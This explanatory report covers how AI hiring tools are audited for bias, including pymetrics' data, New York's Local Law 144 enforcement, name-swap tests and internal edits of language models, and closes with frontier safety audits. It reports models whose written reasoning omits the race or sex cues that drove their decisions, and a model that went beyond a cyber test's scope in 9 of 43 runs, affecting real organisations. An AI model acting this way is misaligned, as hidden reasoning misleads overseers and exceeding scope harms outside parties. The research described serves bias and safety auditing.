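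### What pooling hid at pymetrics

The best evidence on pooling comes from pymetrics, a vendor that tests job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. To build a model for a job, pymetrics has at least 50 people who already do that job play the games, then trains the model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score at least 50 out of 100, and the rest are unlikely to advance.

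In 2023 pymetrics had its tool audited for Local Law 144. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022, pooled across jobs and employers. Compared with white applicants, Black applicants had an impact ratio of 0.915 and Asian applicants 0.917. Pymetrics ran the tests itself, and BABL AI reviewed the methods and samples of the data and gave an overall result of "PASS".

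BABL AI said that it had not certified the model as "bias-free". But the vendor, pymetrics, tells applicants in its summary, *Understanding Your Assessment*, that its yearly audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". Although an audit can satisfy Local Law 144, it cannot ensure that a tool complies with anti-discrimination laws.

The tables also give pass rates of 57.4% for white men and 59.8% for white women, but only 55.4% for all white applicants. These rates are possible only if almost none of the 8,286 white applicants who appear in neither row passed. The same pattern holds for every other racial group, so a recording error seems more likely than a real result. Removing the applicants who appear in neither row would raise the Black impact ratio to about 0.94, so the apparent error didn't hide a gap, but it went uncorrected in an audit.

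Pymetrics later gave its records to independent researchers, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The pooled data gave much the same result as the audit. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

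Then they examined each position separately, because US guidelines on discrimination apply to each job. Pooling can hide a gap in one job, just as it can hide a gap at one employer:

| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 1.00 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 440 of 600 | 420 of 600 | 0.95 |

Job 1 has five times as many applicants as job 2, so it dominates the pooled figures. A significance test on those figures would also miss the gap in job 2 (z is about 1.3), which is clearly significant on its own (z is about 3.1).

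Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap between men and women that exists in no single job. Suppose 80% of applicants pass for job 1 and 20% for job 2, with men and women passing at the same rate within each job. If 80 men and 20 women apply for job 1, and 20 men and 80 women apply for job 2, then 68 of the 100 men pass overall but only 32 of the 100 women.

### The results by position

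Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had given their race.

| Group | Positions examined | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
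| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The last column is higher than the one before it for Black and Asian applicants because the affected positions attracted many of their applications. Nearly 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. If these positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants. The results are worse when race and sex are combined, with about 44% of Black women's applications going to positions with adverse impact against Black women.

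The researchers were testing hundreds of positions, so they used a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, or around four of the 82 flagged for Black applicants. Without the correction, they would have flagged 136.

This is unusually good evidence because it comes from real decisions across many employers and the researchers controlled their own analysis. But it doesn't show that hiring for 82 positions was illegal, since an employer could defend the test as necessary for the job, and the researchers had no data on how well the models predicted performance. US employment law also would not have covered some of these positions, since many applicants were outside the United States and London was the most common city in the data. On the other hand, the researchers think they undercounted the problem because about 60% of applicants had no race on record.

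Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, and an outside study funded by the company found that the seven models it inspected were built to avoid adverse impact. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the new study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the main difference was that earlier research had averaged across positions. The earlier research had also covered far fewer positions. Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

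### Rejected everywhere

The same data show a problem that impact ratios can't detect, even when auditors calculate them for each job. More people were rejected from every position they applied to than would be expected by chance. Of the people who applied to four positions that used pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. The models reject 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions (0.418⁴) and almost nobody from all ten.

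Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one employer, so a person applying to two employers that shared a model could get the same score twice. More often, the models differed but used the same information, because pymetrics stores each person's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days.

The vendor's contribution to this is harder to determine, since some applicants might do badly with any employer. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the companies' rejections looked independent of one another. But its designers had made the fictional applicants equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that would lead several employers to reject the same person. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of sharing a vendor from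 that of being a weak candidate, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

A simulation provides limited evidence. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every job. But applicants would have to apply to 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

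A bias audit could miss all of this. If every employer in the city rejected the same 40% of men and the same 40% of women, every impact ratio would be 1.

### How the city checked the audits

The state comptroller's December 2025 audit examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting,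 which sells such audits.

All 32 companies had published something, so the review could not catch any employer that had published nothing. To find those employers, the department relied mostly on complaints, and it received few. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. DLA Piper also reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

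The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, use the city's technical experts, and check whether employers renew their audits each year. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. The refusal to look for violations matters most, because job seekers who never learn that a tool scored them won't know to complain.

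The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff, and a new research and analytics division that can support complex investigations. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department could now afford to look for violations itself, but it might not do so for hiring tools.

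### What better audits could fix

Many of these faults have practical remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones. Auditors should explain where their data came from, calculate how much the missing data could affect the results, and measure gaps at the cut-off scores that employers use. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to calculate impact ratios for each position. They note that this may conflict with the city's current guidance, whose worked example appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

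Some remedies would only partly work. A public register wouldn't end null compliance if employers could still decide that their tools fall outside the law. The city would have to define covered tools by what they do, not by how much weight an employer says it gives them, or else inspect employers that file nothing. Applicants can always decline to state their race. Examining positions separately leaves fewer people in each comparison, and more than half of pymetrics' 1,746 positions had too little data for the analysis of Black applicants. A good audit would therefore report both pooled and separate results.

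### What a count of outcomes cannot show

Even with complete data and strict enforcement, an impact ratio would not show why a gap exists. In job 2 of the pooling example, the tool passed 40% of one group and 20% of the other. It may have been measuring a skill that the job requires and that fewer applicants in the second group had, or it may have been rewarding a habit that current employees share but that has nothing to do with the work. The counts would be the same in both cases, so an auditor with more applicants could measure the gap more precisely but still not know its cause.

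The pymetrics study also had no causal evidence, Bana told Smith, but she guessed that behaviour in the games is a stand-in for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a person living in poverty may have learned to be more cautious than someone who has never missed a meal. She also pointed out that pymetrics trains its models on employers' current staff, who may not be very diverse.

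Testing her guess would require changing something, such as removing the balloon game from a model, and then scoring the same applicants again to see whether the gap narrows. A matched-input test that swaps a man's name for a woman's would not help, because the games don't collect names.

Impact ratios also describe only past applicants, and future applicants may be different. Suppose a tool passes 80% of people with a certain certificate and 20% of people without it, whatever their race. This year half the applicants in each of two groups have the certificate, so each group passes at 50% and the impact ratio is 1. Next year the employer advertises more widely, and only 20 of every 100 applicants in the second group have the certificate. That group's pass rate falls to 32% (16 of the 20 with the certificate and 16 of the 80 without), while the first group's stays at 50%. The impact ratio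 is now 0.64 even though the tool is the same, and nothing in the previous year's ratio indicated that this could happen.

The problem is greater for new customers of pymetrics. A new customer can rely entirely on an audit of other employers' data, but pymetrics normally trains a separate model for each employer and role, so the audit might not cover the model the new customer is about to use.

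## Testing language models for bias from outside and inside

Pymetrics' games don't collect names, but the résumés that a language model screens often include them. In a matched-input test, an auditor gives the model the same résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and checks whether the decision changes. Unlike a count of outcomes, this test can show that the name caused the decision.

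### From employers to language models

The method comes from experiments on employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each one a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 sent, while those with African-American-sounding names got one for about every 15, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused the difference.

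An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. A language model that handles each request separately will not, so an auditor can show it both versions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and about 6,000 real US job postings. For each posting they made four pairs of fictional candidates who were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black one. They estimated this quantity:

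gap = (% of white-named candidates called back) − (% of Black-named candidates called back)

Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It called back only the white-named candidate in 953 of them and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

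If names made no difference, those 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even, where b and c are the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

### What the test can and cannot prove

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews. An auditor swaps the men's and women's names on all 200 résumés and runs the tool again. If no decision changes, the names had no effect, and the difference in interview rates must come from something else in the résumés, such as career gaps. If 15 of the rejected women get interviews under men's names, the auditor has evidence of disparate treatment.

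A tool that penalizes career gaps can pass this test and still cause disparate impact, because it applies the same penalty whatever name is on the résumé.

Names also signal more than race or sex. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked about 4,000 people in the United States to judge 600 names. Respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. A model that rejects a Black-sounding name might therefore be responding to the class it signals. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were doing this, but their result can't be assumed to hold for language models.

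Researchers can avoid the problem by stating the candidate's race or sex outright, but real résumés rarely do that.

### Separating qualifications from stand-ins

Swapping names also doesn't measure the rest of the gap between groups' scores, some of which an employer might be able to defend. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 fictional résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that names, addresses, education and experience vary together roughly as they do among real workers. They then estimated how much of a group's lower score comes through education and experience, and how much through names and addresses.

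Suppose white applicants score 70 on average and Black applicants 62. The auditor estimates what the average would be if the two groups' characteristics were mixed:

| Education and experience typical of | Names and addresses typical of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | White applicants | 70 |
| White applicants | Black applicants | 67 |
| Black applicants | White applicants | 65 |
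| Black applicants | Black applicants | 62 |

Changing only education and experience lowers the score by five points (70 to 65, or 67 to 62), and changing only names and addresses lowers it by three (70 to 67, or 65 to 62). In practice, the two ways of calculating each effect can give different results, so Yu and colleagues average them.

In eight models, this method found five patterns of discrimination that overall measures had missed. It relies on a judgement about which characteristics are legitimate, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other classifications are possible. In *Griggs*, for example, the company's diploma requirement looked like a qualification but did not predict performance.

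### Which groups the models favour

GPT-3.5's preference for white names resembles the one researchers have found among US employers. Of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no gap by race or sex.

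Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and human preferences. But the study included only one model from 2023, so it could not show that models of that generation generally favoured white candidates.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training. They stated each candidate's race, sex and disability status explicitly. Post-training increased the models' preference for women and for Black candidates about fivefold, and it more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6%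 less likely than others. An audit that met only the minimum requirements of Local Law 144 would miss the disability penalty.

The direction of bias can also depend on what the auditor asks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version.

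Besides changing names and pronouns in these versions, the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When they used the same descriptions for both sexes in 300 of the résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

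*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a similar contrast in older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an identical man, but most offered women less pay. An audit that looked only at hiring decisions would have reported a bias in favour of women and missed the lower pay.

### How realistic details changed the results

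In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether models that pass simple bias tests remain fair when the task looks more like real hiring. They took real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One said that race and gender must not influence the decision in either direction, and warned of legal consequences.

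In the simple version of the test, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. These changes produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. Mistral Small's gap, for example, rose from about 2 points to 11. When the researchers added details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

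Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing it left them about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with details from General Motors and Palantir.

It was hard to predict which prompts would cause a gap. Asking the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering eliminated the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction.

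Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. The four open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in that test, so few candidates can have been close enough to the borderline for a slight preference to change the decision. With the realistic details added, Mistral Small accepted only 40%.

This affects how to interpret cleaner results from newer models. Gao and colleagues gave each model the company's name and the job's location, but didn't describe the company's culture or limit how many candidates the model could accept. GPT-5.4-mini might not do as well with those details added. Even Karvonen and Marks's more realistic test left out detailed job descriptions, which most real screening would include.

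### What the written reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks also checked whether a person reading the models' reasoning would have noticed the bias. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. In conditions where the models showed a significant gap, neither method found any case of a model giving race or gender as a reason.

The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely, since it can reason at length before it answers. In one test, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Its reasoning never included race or sex as a factor.

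In one example, the model assessed the same résumé, from an IT specialist with a military background, under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both assessments listed the candidate's long experience and engineering degree as strengths, and the résumé's format and the lack of private-sector experience as weaknesses. The model rated the strengths as outweighing the weaknesses for Williams, but not for Baker. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

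### Editing race and sex inside the model

Since instructions did not reliably remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' activations. They used a method called affine concept editing, which moves every activation to a neutral point between two groups. At each layer of the model, it works like this for sex:

1. Run the model on texts about women and texts about men, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
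2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that entry normally varies (its standard deviation, σ), so that entries with naturally large swings don't dominate. This step is called whitening. Then scale the result to length one. This gives the concept direction, u.
3. Take each group's average reading along that direction, and find the midpoint, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.
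4. Whenever the model processes a new text, shift each activation v so that its reading equals the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The researchers did the same for race and applied both corrections at every layer and every position in the text.

For example, suppose activations have only two numbers. The average is (9, 16) for women and (3, 0) for men, so the difference is (6, 16). If the two numbers normally vary by 2 and 4, dividing the difference by those amounts gives (3, 4), and scaling to length one gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The average readings are 18.2 for women and 1.8 for men, so the midpoint is 10.

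A new résumé has the activation (10, 15), which gives a reading of 6 + 12 = 18. That is 8 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8):

| | Activation before | Reading before | Activation after | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for women | (9, 16) | 18.2 | (4.08, 9.44) | 10 |
| Average for men | (3, 0) | 1.8 | (7.92, 6.56) | 10 |
| New résumé | (10, 15) | 18 | (5.2, 8.6) | 10 |

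Ordinary ablation would have set the reading to zero, which is below the average for either group. The resulting activation would be unusual for the model and could hurt its performance. Karvonen and Marks found that setting readings to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit leaves some information about sex in the activations. In the example, the two averages have the same reading afterwards but are still different activations, because whitening changed the direction of the edit. A model could still use the remaining difference to tell the groups apart. Only a test of the edited model can show how much this matters.

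### How well the edit worked

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The researchers calculated the directions from short, artificial scenarios written by a language model, but the edit still worked on real résumés with company details.

They could edit only the four models whose weights were publicly available. The cost in general ability, measured by a broad multiple-choice test called MMLU, varied between them:

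| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In the simple test, acceptance rates changed by less than 2 percentage points. In the realistic test, Mistral Small's rate fell from 40% to 33%, while Gemma-3 12B's rose from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but the correction seems unlikely to explain all of Gemma's 13-point rise. The largest average racial gap in their main comparison was 11 points. Closing a gap that size by accepting more white candidates would raise the overall rate by only about 5.5 points if half the candidates were white, and closing the gender gap the same way would probably add less. An auditor should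 therefore check an edited model's decisions as a whole, as well as the gap between groups.

An employer that uses GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini through an online service cannot make this edit because it does not have the weights, but the developer could. The law might not allow a correction designed around race, even if it is technically possible.

### Searching for biases automatically

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to look at race and sex. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that proposes its own candidate biases and tests them with black-box access. They looked for "unverbalized" biases, which change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning.

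The system sorts the inputs, such as résumés, into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests characteristics that might affect a decision. For each suggestion, the system makes two versions of many inputs, one with the characteristic and one without. Another model checks that nothing else important has changed. This check removed 42% of the suggestions.

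The system then compares decisions using McNemar's test. Testing many characteristics at once would produce false alarms, so the system divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of characteristics. With 50 characteristics, each has to be significant at the 0.1% level (z = 3.29).

To save money, the system can stop early if the evidence is already very strong. Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm, so the threshold is much higher at the start. The required z is the final value divided by the square root of the share of data used so far. After a quarter of the data, that is 3.29 ÷ √0.25 = 6.58. The system also drops candidates that are unlikely to become significant. These rules cut requests to the model by about a third.

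Finally, the system checks the model's responses in the cases where the decision changed. If the model cited the characteristic as a reason in more than 30% of them, the system does not count the characteristic as unverbalized.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, they used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found unverbalized biases favouring women in five models and Black candidates in five. The gender and race biases in the other two tasks also favoured women and minorities. They also found less obvious biases: one model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages, and two favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

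Arcuschin and colleagues found effects in hiring that were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 in Karvonen and Marks's study. One likely reason for the difference is that the models in the newer study always wrote out their reasoning, which had sometimes reduced the gaps in the earlier one. Arcuschin and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because their strict controls discard borderline results. That is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not to think that the ones they found are larger than reported, because a strict cut-off tends to select effects that happened to look large in the sample.

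To check the system, the researchers instructed a model to apply particular biases, either secretly or openly. The system found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. However, it can find only biases that the first language model suggests.

Models also differ in how much they disclose. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related characteristic in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. An auditor who reads the models' reasoning might therefore find a bias in one model and miss the same bias in another.

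### When the résumé has no name

An employer without access to a model's weights could try removing names from résumés before giving them to the model. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this with 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. On average, five models gave female-named candidates 0.16 points more on a ten-point scale than identical male-named ones. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. However, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with names removed.

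In that experiment the name was almost the only clue to the candidate's sex, but real résumés often contain others. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with particular ethnic groups or with men or women. One version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, while another might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque.

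The tested models could identify each candidate's intended ethnicity from languages, and sex from hobbies and activities, almost perfectly. Across 18 models, the versions associated with Chinese men usually did best, followed by those associated with white men and Chinese or white women in varying order. Versions associated with Indian and Malay candidates did worst. In the American-style tests, models instead preferred Black and female candidates, so an audit from one country may be a poor guide to bias in another.

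A robotics club could also indicate relevant skill, which would make some of these preferences defensible. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the language, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models they tested, even though none of the jobs required a particular language. They used deliberately obvious clues, so their results show that models can respond to such clues but don't measure how often this harms real applicants.

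On average, asking the models to explain their decisions slightly increased the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups, though the effect varied from model to model.

### Looking for racial associations in medical models

Karvonen and Marks edited a direction they had chosen to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest associations that nobody specified. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used sparse autoencoders to examine how two of Google's Gemma-2 models processed hospital records.

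They ran discharge summaries from Black and white patients through each model and looked for the feature that best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. Given one Black and one white patient chosen at random, the best feature would rank the Black patient higher 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one, compared with 50% by chance.

In both models, the feature was active on phrases such as "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. More worryingly, it was also active on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

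Labels from other settings were a poor guide to what features meant in the hospital records. One feature was labeled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" because it had been active on text about replacing car parts, but in the hospital records it was active on heart-valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had to write new labels based on medical text.

To test whether the race feature could affect decisions, the researchers increased its activity while each model judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Doing the same with a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the explanations mentioned race as a reason.

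These results show that the models contain a link between race and violence, and that a strong enough intervention can activate it. They don't measure how differently the models would treat a Black patient in practice, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the intervention to get a high rate of "yes" answers without too much damage to the quality of the text.

The researchers then tried to reduce bias by switching the feature off. They first asked the models to invent patients with particular conditions, and compared this with simply telling the models to avoid stereotypes:

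| Condition | Share of invented patients who were Black | After an instruction | After switching off the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature worked better than the instruction in all three cases. It had much less effect in more realistic tasks, where the models assessed a patient's risk of a condition from their notes or decided whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace changed only the patient's stated race and found a significant difference in all five combinations of task and model they tested. When deciding on pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients, while the larger one favoured white patients.

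This time they switched off every race-related feature they could find, seven in one model and nine in the other. The models' preference for "yes" over "no" changed by less than 3% in all five tasks. The racial difference narrowed slightly in two tasks and did not change in the other three. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four tasks but overcorrected in the fifth.

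Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, race may be spread more widely through the models and mixed with medical concepts. If so, removing it could also remove information that doctors need. An auditor who switched off a race feature and saw no change could not conclude that race had no effect, because that would have been wrong in three of these tasks.

### What the internal work added

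Karvonen and Marks found every gap in their study by comparing decisions, which requires only black-box access. Looking inside the models gave them a more reliable way to correct the bias than instructions, and better evidence of what had caused it.

That evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers removed candidates' names and instead listed membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, so the models could have been responding to something other than race. But when the researchers applied their edit, which they had built without any information about colleges, the gap shrank substantially. This suggests that the colleges and the earlier racial cues affected decisions through the same internal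 representation.

This representation may still include more than race. If the texts used to find the direction relied partly on names, the direction could also reflect the class or education those names suggest. The experiment makes race a much more likely explanation than a preference for one particular college, but it cannot rule out another trait that names and colleges both signal.

Wang and colleagues used internal evidence in a similar way. After measuring the effects of post-training by comparing the models' decisions, they examined one model, Olmo-3-32B, layer by layer. In the final layer, post-training had shifted the contribution of race and gender towards hiring and the contribution of disability away from it. This supports their account of where the bias came from, though they needed the behavioural results to know what to look for.

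Karvonen and Marks tried to predict bias from models' internal features. They checked whether models with more race- and gender-related features influencing their answers in simple tests showed larger gaps in realistic ones. They saw a possible correlation but drew no firm conclusion, because they had only a few models and many ways of doing the analysis. They also tried to predict which instructions against bias would fail, but the results were inconsistent.

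## How safety audits work and how they differ from bias audits

Researchers who test hiring tools for bias have thousands of decisions to compare. Safety auditors have far fewer cases to count, because the harms they worry about are rare or have never happened.

### What a safety auditor examines

A safety audit can cover what the model can do, how it tends to behave, how well safeguards stop people from misusing it, and whether the developer follows its own safety framework. A safety framework is a document that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

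Auditors test for dangerous capabilities by giving a model hard tasks and looking for the point at which it fails. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that every public model evaluated by METR had failed, and the tasks were not hard enough to reveal a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

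For the next version, Mythos 5.1, the evaluators relied mainly on what Anthropic gave them. METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed an employee. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

A model's tendencies are separate from its capabilities, because a model may be able to do something harmful and never do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5's capabilities by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI therefore also learned something about the model's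 tendencies.

AISI ran that test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. An auditor testing the safeguards leaves them on and tries to get past them.

Checking whether a developer follows its framework involves records and judgement as well as tests. Anthropic's framework, for example, has an early warning threshold for models that could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. A developer can therefore judge the risk correctly and still misjudge whether its own rules have come into effect.

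Most of this work is not an audit in the strict sense, because there is rarely an agreed standard to audit against. METR wrote in an earlier statement about its role that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

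Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks, including the risks from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. Auditors therefore don't have to reach any specified conclusion and can't demand access under the law.

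New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and it sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It does not require an annual outside audit either.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, so nobody has carried one out yet. How much the audits reveal will depend on their criteria. If an auditor checks a company only against the company's own framework, a vague framework will be easier to satisfy than a precise one.

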